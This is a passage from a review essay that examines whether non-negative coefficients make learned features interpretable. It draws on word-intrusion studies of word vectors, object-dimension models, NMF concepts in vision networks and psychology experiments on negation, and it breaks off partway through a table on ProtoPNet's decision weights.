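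But a low consistency score does not mean that a feature is hard to understand. Cui and colleagues give the example of a feature for blue sky, which is active for both birds and planes. Training raises this feature for two copies of one bird picture and lowers it for a bird paired with a plane. Non-negative features cannot offset the similarity it creates between birds and planes, so they designed BayesNCL to switch such features off. This improves the consistency score, even though "blue sky" is as easy to understand as "bird".

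The same objection applies to parts, because different classes can share them, as birds and planes share wings and cars and trucks share wheels. A network that learned the parts in Lee and Seung's argument would score badly on class consistency, while one that learned a single prototype per class would score perfectly. NCL's high scores are therefore better evidence that it groups similar images than that it finds parts.

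A high score can also mislead, because labels show which images activate a feature but not what in those images activates it. If every photograph of one kind of fish shows a fisherman's hands, a feature for hands could look like a perfect feature for that fish. Someone who named it "fish" would then wrongly predict that it activates on pictures of fish in the sea.

Sparse CLIP's features can be named without class labels because captions and images activate the same features. Qin and colleagues looked up which of 98,619 words activate each feature most. They found that the top words closely matched the top images for most features, including "dog" and "cat". Others were mixed, such as one that responds to both dog roses and rose hips. Features could also change meaning during training, as when one moved from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham". Qin and colleagues judged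 the matches themselves and had no signed model for comparison.

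## Studies in which people judge the features

In the image experiments, researchers mostly judged their own features or scored them against class labels. In the early 2010s, word-vector researchers began asking other people to judge their features, and later projects did the same for features of object photographs and of the inner layers of vision networks.

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and each position in the list is a dimension. An algorithm learns the vector from how people use the word in a large collection of text. Common starting points, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word about 300 positive and negative numbers, almost none of them zero. If a method rewrites these vectors as weighted sums of atoms, a word's coefficients form its new vector, and each new dimension is one feature.

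### The word intrusion test

Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to find out how people interpret topic models. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, give this example of an item for word vectors:

naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity.

The first four words have the largest values on one dimension, and "identity" is the intruder. A judge sees the five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. It stands out if the dimension has a recognizable theme; otherwise the judge can only guess, with a 20 percent chance of being right. Some studies show five top words plus an intruder, which lowers that chance to about 17 percent.

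The intruder must rank in the lower half of the dimension under test and in the top tenth of some other dimension. The second condition keeps out words that no dimension represents strongly, which judges might reject just because they look odd.

The test is still widely used. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation of interpretability and uses it to compare two methods on French words. The two methods got about equal results.

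A high score means that a dimension's top few words belong together. It does not measure whether people understand the moderate values or could predict a new word's coefficient. The test also works only when several words share a feature. A dictionary with one atom per word would be trivial to label, but judges would score at chance because only one word would have a nonzero coefficient on each atom.

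The test also uses only a feature's most positive words, but the choice of which end of a signed feature to call positive is arbitrary. A signed feature can therefore fail the test even when its negative end is readable.

### Sparse vectors with negative values

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the intruder test to word vectors in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012). Their method, NNSE, factorizes statistics about which words occur together, using non-negative coefficients and a sparsity penalty. They compared it with the dense, signed vectors produced by singular value decomposition. Judges found about 92 percent of the intruders with NNSE, far more than with the other vectors. But the two methods differ in both sign and sparsity, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Faruqui and colleagues later cited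 the paper once as evidence that sparsity improves interpretability and once as evidence that non-negativity does.

Faruqui and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. They started from four public sets of word vectors and rewrote each set as a weighted sum of atoms, using many more atoms than the original vectors had dimensions. Their paper contains two methods, and the difference between them decides what the result means. Method A minimizes

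‖X − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ + τ‖D‖²,

where X holds the original vectors, D the atoms and A the coefficients. The λ term is the usual sparsity penalty on the coefficients, while the τ term keeps the atoms from growing too large. Nothing in this formula restricts the signs. Method B adds the rule that coefficients must be non-negative, and then replaces every nonzero coefficient with 1.

The judges saw vectors from method A, which have both positive and negative coefficients. Faruqui and colleagues left method B out of the interpretability tests. Their figure showing method A's vectors for six words marks the negative values in red.

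They took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of the four sets, which gave 100 items for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered every item. On the original vectors they found 61, 53 and 56 percent of the intruders, and on the sparse vectors 71, 70 and 72 percent. The averages are 57 and 71 percent. (The text describes this as a rise in agreement between the judges, but the table of results lists these figures as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 percent.)

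Non-negativity cannot explain the gain of 14 points, since both sets of vectors contain negative numbers. Sparsity is the obvious candidate, but the number of dimensions also changed. One set grew from 50 dimensions to 500, so the 25 dimensions with the highest variance were half of the original dimensions but only a twentieth of the sparse ones. Picking the top 25 from a longer list may have favoured the sparse vectors.

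The human results in this study support only the claim that sparsity makes representations interpretable. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless cites the study, among other work, as support for the hypothesis that sparsity and non-negativity make representations interpretable.

### Adding the sign rule to a standard method

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, added a non-negativity constraint to Skip-Gram, the word2vec method that trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. They used no sparsity penalty, so their experiment comes closest to testing the constraint on its own with human judges.

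Skip-Gram learns from real pairs of neighbouring words and from random pairs. It scores a pair with vectors u and w as σ(u · w) = 1/(1 + exp(−u · w)), which should be close to 1 for real neighbours and close to 0 for random pairs. After each pair, it updates one of the vectors by the rule

u ← u + γ[I − σ(u · w)]w,

where γ is the step size and I is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. Luo and colleagues simply set any number that falls below zero back to zero after the update.

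Their first version, NPG, does only this. The second, IPG, first checks how many of the vector's positive numbers would cross zero in one step. If the share is too large, it multiplies the step size by 0.6 and checks again, until fewer than one in sixty would cross or the step size reaches a minimum. With 300 dimensions, that means fewer than five. IPG does this to avoid setting so many numbers to zero at once that the vector loses the word's meaning.

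Judges saw five top words and an intruder for each dimension, though the paper does not give the number of judges:

| Method | Coefficients | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-Gram | Signed | 32.62% |
| NPG | Non-negative | 61.40% |
| IPG | Non-negative | 94.80% |
| NNSE | Non-negative, with a sparsity penalty | 92.00% |

Both non-negative versions beat Skip-Gram by a wide margin, which is the best human evidence for the moderate reading of the claim. But IPG beats NPG by 33 points, more than the 29 points by which NPG beats Skip-Gram. NPG and IPG have the same non-negativity constraint and differ only in how they choose the step size, so the way an algorithm enforces the constraint can matter as much as the constraint itself.

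Luo and colleagues' method also differs from Skip-Gram in giving each word its own learning rate and in using one vector per word, where Skip-Gram keeps separate vectors for a word as target and as context. IPG's vectors also matched human ratings of word similarity better than Skip-Gram's on all three test sets (71.7 against 67.4 on one of them), so these differences may have improved the vectors in ways unrelated to sign.

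The sign rule produces zeros here even without a sparsity penalty, much as it does in non-negative contrastive learning. The dot product of two non-negative vectors is never below zero, so σ(u · w) is never below 0.5. The update for a random pair therefore subtracts at least 0.5γ times w from u, even when the two words already have nothing in common. This moves u towards zero wherever w is positive, unless real pairs push it back up. In ordinary Skip-Gram, this pressure fades once the dot product is strongly negative. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of the values are zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain came through sparsity.

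### Two non-negative codes with very different scores

Subramanian and colleagues ran the largest of these intrusion tests. Their method, SPINE, re-encodes GloVe or word2vec vectors using an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, an early relative of the sparse autoencoders now used on language models. A capped ReLU keeps each coefficient between 0 and 1.

Two penalties make the code sparse. The first applies when a latent's average coefficient over all words exceeds a target of 0.15. A latent can meet that target and still be weakly active on every word, so the second penalty pushes each coefficient z towards 0 or 1 by adding z(1 − z), which is zero at both ends and highest at 0.5. For example, four coefficients of 0.5 add a total penalty of 1, while two ones and two zeros have the same average and add none.

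The comparison included the original vectors and SPOWV, the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, also with 1,000 dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues describe SPOWV as non-negative, so they appear to have used the non-negative version rather than the signed one that the 2015 judges saw. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 300 items per method. Three workers answered each item. The majority choice counted, with a random pick if all three differed.

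| | Original vectors (signed, dense) | SPOWV (non-negative, sparse) | SPINE (non-negative, sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from GloVe | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| Starting from word2vec | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |

With five words per item, chance is 20 percent, so people could make almost no sense of GloVe's dimensions. SPINE's were far easier to understand. But SPOWV is also described as sparse and non-negative, and when it was applied to GloVe vectors, people scored only 8 percentage points above chance on its dimensions. If that description is right, this result refutes the strong reading and counts against any version of the joint reading that requires only sparse, non-negative coefficients.

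It is not certain what went wrong with SPOWV. Subramanian and colleagues print a formula for it that restricts both the coefficients and the atoms to non-negative numbers. GloVe vectors contain negative entries, which no sum of non-negative terms can reproduce, so a program that followed the formula exactly would fit the data badly. Faruqui and colleagues print the same restriction on the atoms but write that they constrain only the coefficients.

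The tuning also favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that earlier work had found to agree with human judges, whereas SPOWV kept the settings its inventors recommended, which they had tuned for word similarity. Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing SPINE's two penalties with an ordinary penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and the coherence score was lower at the same reconstruction error. Both versions required non-negative coefficients, so the difference came from the kind of sparsity. They did not train a version that allowed negative coefficients, so their results cannot support their conclusion about non-negativity.

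Agreement between judges does not by itself show that they have understood a feature. On the GloVe items, at least two of the three workers chose the same word 76 percent of the time, compared with the 52 percent expected from random guessing. Yet the final answers were right only 23 percent of the time, so at least two thirds of the shared answers must have been words other than the intruder.

Subramanian and colleagues also print lists of top words for each dimension, and GloVe's lists look like nonsense. One is "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational". They chose the words with the highest absolute values, which mixes the two ends of a signed dimension. A dimension with place names at one end and computing terms at the other would look incoherent even if each end made sense. The intrusion test ranked words from positive to negative, so this problem does not affect its scores.

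Only comparisons within a study reveal much about the effect of the non-negativity constraint, because the studies used very different tests. The 2015 study, in which signed sparse vectors scored 71 percent, used the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each set and averaged across judges. The 2017 study, in which non-negative sparse vectors scored 28 to 42 percent, sampled dimensions at random and took a majority vote among paid workers.

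### The same sparse code with and without the constraint

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained the sparse code of Faruqui and colleagues on the same word vectors with and without the non-negativity constraint, using 3,000 dimensions and the same penalties both times. The human studies lack this comparison. Park, Bak and Oh used a formula instead of human judges because they had too many conditions for people to judge.

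Their distance ratio is the average distance between the intruder and the top five words, divided by the average distance among the top five. If the intruder is 0.9 away from the top words on average, and the top words are 0.6 away from one another on average, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is as close to the top words, on average, as they are to one another.

| Distance ratio | Skip-Gram | GloVe |
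|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse, signed | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse, non-negative | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Rotated, signed (best rotation for each) | 1.596 | 1.289 |

The non-negativity constraint lowered the score slightly on Skip-Gram and raised it slightly on GloVe. Taken at face value, these results mean that the constraint makes almost no difference to coherence once a code is sparse.

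The measure is questionable, though, because it ranks the sparse signed vectors below the originals, while the judges in Faruqui and colleagues' study found the sparse ones clearly easier. The two studies tested different dimensions, which may explain part of the conflict. The formula may also be biased against sparse codes if it measures distances within each code, because two words that share few active features are far apart even if they have a theme in common. That would push the ratios for both sparse codes towards 1 and could hide a real difference between them.

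Park and colleagues' own method rotates the original vectors so that each word has a few large values and each dimension has a few words with large values, a technique that psychologists use to make questionnaire factors readable. It requires neither exact zeros nor a sign rule. The rotation minimizes a criterion, and the part that applies to words multiplies the squares of each word's values in pairs and adds up the products. A word at (1, 0) contributes 0, while the same word rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) has two squares of 0.5 and contributes their product, 0.25. Because the values are squared, their signs don't affect the criterion. In the version with orthogonal dimensions, the rotation also leaves every angle between words unchanged, so the rise from 1.258 to 1.596 on Skip-Gram comes entirely from a better choice of axes.

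One randomly chosen rotated dimension has the top words "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", and another has "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". So features can look readable without a sign constraint, at least by this measure and in a short list of examples.

Park and colleagues also scored both ends of each dimension. With the best rotation for Skip-Gram, the positive ends averaged 1.596 and the negative ends 1.499. But a dimension rarely had two good ends, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.73. When the researchers used whichever end had the larger values, the ratio rose to 2.442. An intrusion test that always shows the positive end would understate how readable these features are.

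The two ends of a dimension were seldom opposites like hot and cold. One dimension has "depends", "depend" and "rely" at the positive end and words that follow them in sentences, "on", "upon" and "onto", at the negative end. Others have a clear theme at only one end. A non-negative feature that covered just that end would lose little that a person could use.

### Object dimensions learned from human choices

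Research on how people perceive objects also uses non-negative features. Hebart and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Natural Objects Underlying Human Similarity Judgements*, showed participants three photographs at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Unlike word vectors, which describe text, the features in this study describe the participants' choices.

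The model gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their lists. If the participant sees objects i, j and k, the model predicts that k is the odd one out with probability

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

Suppose the dimensions are "animal", "red" and "round", and the objects are an apple at (0, 1, 1), a fire engine at (0, 2, 0) and a dog at (2, 0, 0). The apple and the fire engine have a dot product of 2 because both are red, and the other two pairs have a dot product of 0. The model gives the dog a 79 percent chance of being the odd one out.

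Training fits the numbers to the choices, but no number may be negative, and a penalty on their total size keeps most of them near zero. Hebart and colleagues obtained 49 dimensions for 1,854 objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later version with 66 dimensions, trained on 4.7 million choices. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the model must rely on dimensions that many objects share.

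To name the dimensions, Hebart and colleagues showed people the photographs sorted by their values on each dimension and asked for a label. Some dimensions describe appearance, such as "red" and "round", while others describe what a thing is, such as "animal-related". In a further test, people placed objects on a scale made from the sorted photographs, and these ratings predicted much of the similarity between the objects. This task is much more demanding than word intrusion because participants had to judge how much of a feature each object had, not only recognize extreme examples.

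Non-negativity has a clear meaning here. Adding the same amount to every object's value for "red" would change the predicted choices, so the zero point cannot be shifted freely as it can in semi-NMF with an offset. A value of zero means that the dimension adds nothing to an object's similarity to any other object. Two objects with nothing in common have a similarity of zero, the lowest possible score.

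These results don't separate the effect of the sign rule from that of sparsity. The model uses only dot products, so without some restriction its dimensions could rotate freely, as in contrastive learning. The sign rule and the size penalty both limit this freedom, and the sign rule also fixes which end of a dimension is positive. People named the dimensions of a model with both restrictions. A signed model with the same penalty might have given similar dimensions with some signs flipped, or it might have combined "red" and "green" into one axis that people found harder to name. Only a naming study with such a model could distinguish between these possibilities.

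*Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same kind of analysis to more than 1.8 million judgements about 600 photographs of materials. It reports 36 readable dimensions, such as "green" and "repetitive".

Two studies from 2025 applied this approach to AI systems. Du and colleagues, in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected odd-one-out choices from language models and found 66 dimensions that people could largely interpret. Mahner and colleagues, in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, derived choices from an image classifier and found that its dimensions reflected visual properties more than meaning, the reverse of the pattern in people. These studies are evidence that the approach works on more than human data. However, both used sparse, non-negative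 dimensions for models and people alike, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of the sign rule.

### Concepts from vision networks

Researchers who want to explain an image classifier often apply NMF to one of its layers. A convolutional layer divides the image into a grid and computes a list of numbers, one per channel, for each position. After a ReLU, these numbers are all non-negative. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues treated each position as a data point and used NMF to combine hundreds of channels into a few groups. Each group is an atom, and its coefficients form a map of where in the image the group is active.

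The atoms and coefficients are both non-negative, so Lee and Seung's argument about cancellation applies fully to this layer. But the atoms add up to channel activity rather than light, so an atom need not correspond to a visible part of an object. One group can still cancel another's effect in later layers, as with the groups of neurons in language models. Olah and colleagues presented their groups in interactive figures and left readers to judge them.

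*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang et al., 2021) compares concepts from NMF, PCA and clustering on how faithfully they reproduce the network's behaviour and how meaningful human participants find them. NMF gave the best results overall.

NMF's advantage over PCA is consistent with a benefit from non-negative coefficients, but the comparison has the same confounds as Lee and Seung's original one. Non-negativity cannot explain NMF's advantage over clustering, because clustering coefficients are never negative either. NMF differs from clustering in that it can combine several concepts at one position.

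Thomas Fel and colleagues asked whether such concepts are useful to people. Their method, introduced in *CRAFT* (2023), extracts concepts with NMF and then estimates how much each one matters for the classifier's decision. The usual alternative, an attribution method, produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced the decision. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that in tests with users, heat maps were enough to expose a bias in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. Fel suggests that one reason may be that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not what it detected there.

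In the user study for *CRAFT*, participants saw explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. The concepts helped significantly more than earlier methods in two of three scenarios. Predicting a model's behaviour is a harder test of understanding than naming a group of pictures, and no study of word vectors used a similar test. But the study compared the concepts with heat maps, not with a signed dictionary, which might have helped participants just as much.

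### Which comparisons isolate the sign

An experiment to isolate the effect of non-negative coefficients would need two codes for the same data, with the same number of atoms and the same share of zeros, only one of which requires non-negative coefficients. Judges would also need to see the examples with the most positive and most negative coefficients for every signed feature. Park and colleagues nearly met the first requirement with their two sparse codes, but had no judges. Among the studies with human judges, the one by Luo and colleagues came closest to this design.

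| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | Does it isolate the sign of the coefficients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell | Sparse non-negative and dense signed word vectors | Non-negative vectors far better, at about 92% | No, sparsity changes too |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Sparse signed and dense signed word vectors | 71% and 57% | No, both are signed |
| Luo and colleagues | Non-negative and signed Skip-Gram | 61% or 95%, and 33% | Partly, but the learning rates, the shared vectors and probably the sparsity also change |
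| Subramanian and colleagues | SPINE and the original vectors | 68–75% and 23–26% | No, sparsity and width change too |
| Subramanian and colleagues | SPINE and SPOWV | 68–75% and 28–42% | No, both are described as non-negative |
| Park and colleagues | Sparse vectors with and without the sign rule | Almost no difference | Nearly, but a formula replaces the judges |
| Hebart and colleagues | People's names and ratings for one set of object dimensions | People could name and use them | No, the model is both sparse and non-negative |
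| Du and colleagues; Mahner and colleagues | Object dimensions from AI systems and from people | Readable dimensions in both | No, the sign rule is the same throughout |
| Zhang and colleagues | NMF, PCA and clustering | NMF best overall | No, atoms, orthogonality and sparsity also differ |
| Fel and colleagues | NMF concepts and heat maps | Concepts better in two of three scenarios | No, there is no signed dictionary |

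## How people handle absence and opposites

The studies with human judges rarely isolated the sign of the coefficients, but the case for non-negative features also depends on a more general assumption that people grasp a feature more easily when it is present than when it counts negatively. Psychologists have tested related ideas for decades, using pigeons, short sentences, lists of properties and rating scales. None of this work studied learned features, and how far it applies to them depends on what a negative coefficient means.

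### Three meanings of a negative coefficient

A negative coefficient can mean that something is absent. Suppose 30 percent of a set of portraits show glasses, and a feature for glasses has the value 1 for those portraits and 0 for the rest. PCA subtracts the average first, which turns the two values into 0.7 and −0.3. The −0.3 removes the faint glasses that the average face contains, so it means "no glasses". Without this subtraction, zero means absence in both signed and non-negative codes.

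A negative coefficient can also mean that the opposite is present. On a signed axis for temperature, −2 might stand for cold, 0 for lukewarm and 2 for hot. A cup of tea at −2 has a definite property with its own name.

The third meaning is a correction to another feature. If an atom for "bird" includes flight, a code might describe a penguin as "bird" minus "flight". The negative coefficient removes part of what "bird" added and doesn't mean that a penguin does the opposite of flying. A reader therefore has to know what "bird" contains to interpret the coefficient. Eigenfaces use many atoms that correct one another in this way, and Lee and Seung objected to this kind of negative coefficient.

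### Learning from what is missing

In the late 1960s, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck at a lighted key. For some birds, a black dot appeared on the key whenever pecking would earn food. For others, the dot appeared whenever pecking would earn nothing. The dot was equally informative in both cases, but Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, reports that pigeons learned to tell two displays apart only when the distinctive feature was on the rewarded display. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

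Jenkins and Sainsbury explained this by where the birds peck. If the dot signals food, pecks at the dot always bring food, while pecks elsewhere on the key bring food only on some trials. The birds come to aim at the dot and have little reason to peck when it is missing. If the dot signals no food, the birds learn to avoid it and peck at the rest of the key. But the rest of the key is there on every trial, and pecking it still brings food on some of them, so the birds keep pecking.

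On this account, the effect need not reflect a general difficulty with absence. It also depends on how much of the display the feature covers. Pigeons learned faster with the feature on the rewarded display when it covered 0.5 percent of the area, but faster with it on the unrewarded display when it covered 7 percent.

*The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (Newman, Wolff and Hearst, 1980) reported the effect in adults too. People were better at working out which displays were correct when a distinctive element marked the correct ones rather than the incorrect ones.

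In *Concepts*, a classroom exercise from Tufts University, students repeatedly choose between two numbers, such as 147 and 239, and learn at once whether they were right. The vast majority find the rule within ten trials if the right answer is always the number with a 4, but students almost certainly won't find it within 20 if the right answer is always the number without one.

Tufts University gives no scores, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement. Tufts also asks students to find what a group of numbers have in common, which encourages them to look for something the numbers contain, so the difficulty may come partly from where people look first.

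Visual search shows a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it just as quickly among many plain circles as among a few. But when they look for a plain circle among circles with lines, each additional circle slows them down.

These results suggest that a feature defined by what its examples lack would be hard to name from the examples alone. A judge looking at the top images for "no glasses" would see many faces and might never think of glasses. A method that bans negative coefficients could still learn such a feature, as an atom whose coefficient is positive whenever glasses are missing. This is unlikely with word counts, where a missing word already counts as zero, but a network's activations could contain a direction for "no glasses" as easily as one for "glasses".

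### Sentences with "not"

Clark and Chase (1972) timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" was true of a picture. They theorized that people turn the sentence and the picture into simple statements, then compare the statements in a series of steps, each of which takes time. According to Psychology Software Tools, which offers a version of the task, people judged sentences without "not" faster than sentences with it, and processed "above" faster than "below".

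MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, ran a larger version with 70 students. Each student read a sentence for as long as necessary, pressed a button to replace it with the picture, and then answered "true" or "false". The times are in milliseconds:

| Sentence | Reading time | Answer time, true | Answer time, false | Errors, true | Errors, false |
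|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,575 | 773 | 972 | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Negative | 2,203 | 1,172 | 1,195 | 13.2% | 9.8% |

Negation added 628 milliseconds to reading time and an average of 311 milliseconds to answer time. The extra word "not" may account for some of the added reading time, but it is less likely to explain the slower answers, because the answer timer started only when the picture appeared.

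MacLeod and colleagues compared the answer times with a model by Carpenter and Just, in which a person stores the picture as an affirmative statement, such as "star on top", and compares it with the sentence piece by piece. Each mismatch sends the person back to the start. A true affirmative sentence therefore needs the fewest comparisons. A false affirmative needs one more than that, a false negative four more, and a true negative five more. The model accounted for 89 percent of the variation in answer times between the four types of trial, with each comparison taking about 80 milliseconds.

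A smaller group of students did not fit the model, and their times suggested that they turned the sentence into a mental picture. This group scored much higher on spatial ability but not on verbal ability.

The same experiment also lets us compare negation with opposites. Half the sentences used "below" instead of "above", which added 56 milliseconds to the reading time and 58 to the answer time. "Not" added much more to both. One symbol was always directly above the other, so "star is not above plus" and "star is below plus" describe the same picture. Students therefore took much longer to process the same fact when it was stated as a denial than when it was stated as an opposite.

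Psychology Software Tools suggests that people encode "below" on some level as "not above". If they do, that encoding must take far less effort than processing an explicit "not". According to the abstract of Clark and Chase's paper, their results ruled out the idea that people simply convert "isn't above" into "is below".

The extra time people need to process negation also varies. In *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, Tversky (1975) found that people encode a sentence in words when the picture appears with it, but as a picture when the comparison comes later. With five seconds between the sentence and the picture, they verified negative sentences as quickly as affirmative ones, presumably because they had done the extra processing before the picture appeared.

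Context also changes how people check a negative statement. When the question is "Is the banana peeled?", many people judge the answer "It isn't" by looking for a peeled banana and reversing their response. When the question is "Which one isn't peeled?", they tend to check the negative statement directly, although this still takes longer than checking an affirmative one.

Negation is also easier to understand when only one alternative remains. A door that is not closed must be open, while a coat that is not red could be any other colour. A negative coefficient on a "red" feature is vague if it means only "not red", but specific if it means "green".

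The sentence experiments are good evidence that denials take more effort to read than affirmative statements, but they support a ban on negative coefficients only where a negative coefficient works like a denial. They also measure delays of less than a second in reading English, whereas someone inspecting a learned feature may study it for minutes and see its values as bars or sorted images. A feature that takes half a second longer to read can still be understandable.

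### The properties people list

Asking people to list features can also show which ones they find natural. McRae and colleagues (2005) had about 725 people write down properties of 541 things, such as dogs and chairs. The researchers kept only the properties that at least 5 of the 30 people describing a thing had listed.

Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, repeated the exercise online with 123 people and reported on 638 things. Their sample answers for "turtle" show how heavily people favour what is present. Of 30 people, 23 listed a shell and 18 wrote that turtles swim. The only negative property in the sample, "is not dangerous", came from one person. Devereux and colleagues kept properties that at least two people listed, so even their lower threshold would exclude it.

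One reason for the imbalance is that a list of what something lacks would never end. A turtle has no wheels, leaves or motor, for example. People tend to mention an absence when it breaks an expectation, as when they point out that a penguin can't fly. The task also encouraged positive answers. Participants began each property by choosing from a menu of "is", "has", "does", "made of" and an open option for any other relation, so they had to add a denial as extra text.

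The property lists people produce are the closest match in this literature to sparse, non-negative features. Each thing has a short list, and any property left off it counts as zero. For the 415 things that both projects covered, the lists averaged 12.2 properties per thing in the first project and 14.4 in the second, counting only properties that at least five people gave. The lists are short mainly because people have little interest in what a thing lacks, so sparsity explains this pattern at least as well as sign does.

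The lists also contain opposites. Seven people wrote that a turtle is slow, and others called it big, old or shy. Each word names one end of a scale, and people wrote the end that applied. "Slow" could be its own feature with a positive coefficient or the negative end of a speed axis. The lists are not evidence for either format over the other, but people do seem to want a word for each end.

### Scales with two named ends

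In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum based a method called the semantic differential on such scales. A person rates a concept such as "mother" or "army" on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, including good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. With the midpoint as zero, each rating runs from −3 to 3. Ratings on many scales largely reduced to three signed dimensions, which they called evaluation, potency and activity, and people use all three without training.

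The results show that a negative value is easy to understand when both ends of the axis have names, since people don't need to think of "bad" as a subtraction from "good". But the researchers chose the opposites and printed them on the form, so the results don't show that people would organize concepts this way unprompted.

A signed axis also loses some information. A film rated 0 on an axis from sad to happy might be neither, or it might be very happy in some scenes and very sad in others. Two non-negative features would code these films as (0, 0) and (3, 3), while a signed axis codes both as 0. A signed axis therefore suits opposites that exclude each other better than opposites that can occur together.

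Colours are the best example of opposites that do exclude each other. People see reddish yellows and greenish blues, but under ordinary conditions they never see a reddish green or a yellowish blue. Ewald Hering proposed in the nineteenth century that colour vision works with two opposed pairs, red–green and blue–yellow. In the 1950s, Hurvich and Jameson measured the pairs by cancellation. They measured the redness of a light by how much green light they had to add before it no longer looked at all red.

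People never describe a colour as both red and green, so the two behave like opposite directions of one axis. But people still describe colours with positive amounts. They might call an orange half red and half yellow, but they wouldn't say it contains a negative amount of green. A signed coefficient can be split in the same way into two non-negative ones, at most one of which is above zero. The visual system also uses pairs, since some colour-sensitive cells fire more for red and less for green while others do the reverse.

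These examples suggest that negative values are not inherently hard to understand. But they all involve familiar opposites, and the two ends of Park and colleagues' word-vector dimensions were seldom opposites. A reader who expected pairs like hot and cold would misread most of those dimensions.

### Faces as parts and as wholes

The parts argument also assumes that people understand a whole through its parts. Faces, its standard example, are a poor one as far as human perception is concerned. In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) taught people the names of a set of faces and then tested their memory for single features. In some questions, people saw two noses and had to pick, say, Larry's. In others, they saw two complete faces that differed only in the nose.

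People chose Larry's nose more accurately when it was in his face, even though the rest of the face was the same in both pictures. The advantage did not appear for scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses. Tanaka and Farah concluded that people remember upright faces largely as wholes, without a separate record for each part.

A weighted sum of parts can place a nose and a mouth in the right positions, but it has no term for how the two look together. NMF's atoms may therefore match the words people use for faces better than they match how people recognize faces. That would not be enough to support Lee and Seung's argument, but it is consistent with the claim that a picture of a nose is easy to name.

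Tanaka and Farah's experiment is not about negative coefficients, and none of the studies tests the third meaning, a correction to another feature. The sentence experiments come closest, because some people consider the positive statement first and then reverse it. But they reverse only one statement, which they have just read, while an eigenface code involves dozens of partial cancellations. The claim that people find these cancellations hard to follow still rests on algebra and the look of the eigenfaces. The psychological experiments mostly concern absence and opposites, where the case against negative values is weaker.

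### Negative weights in image classifiers

Researchers who build image classifiers have a similar dispute over negative numbers. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its patches with prototypes. Each prototype is a patch from a training image and belongs to one class, such as a species of bird. The network measures how similar each prototype is to its best-matching patch in the image, then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these similarities.

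At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A patch that looks like a cardinal's crest therefore counts for "cardinal" and against "robin". Late in training, a sparsity penalty pushes the weights for other classes towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on negative reasoning, such as classifying a bird as a robin partly because it has no patch typical of a cardinal.

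Singh and Yow (2021) defended negative reasoning in *These Do Not Look Like Those*. Their network, NP-ProtoPNet, combines positive and negative reasoning, and they present it as an attempt to imitate how people recognize images. They tested it on chest X-rays of people with Covid-19, people with pneumonia and healthy people, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best networks that don't offer such explanations. This shows that a network can use negative reasoning and still predict well, but accuracy doesn't measure whether doctors find the explanations easier to follow.

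The weights in this dispute link a similarity score to a decision, whereas the coefficients in NMF and sparse autoencoders are used to rebuild the input. A weight's sign is also independent of the sign of the score or coefficient it multiplies. ProtoPNet can give negative weights to its similarity scores, even though the scores are all positive. Similarly, a classifier could take non-negative NMF coefficients and count some of them against a class.

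The sign of a decision weight is also less meaningful than it looks. Suppose an image has a similarity of 3 to a robin prototype and 2 to a cardinal prototype, and there is a third class, sparrow, whose prototypes it does not match at all:

| Weights (own class, other classes) | Robin | Cardinal | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
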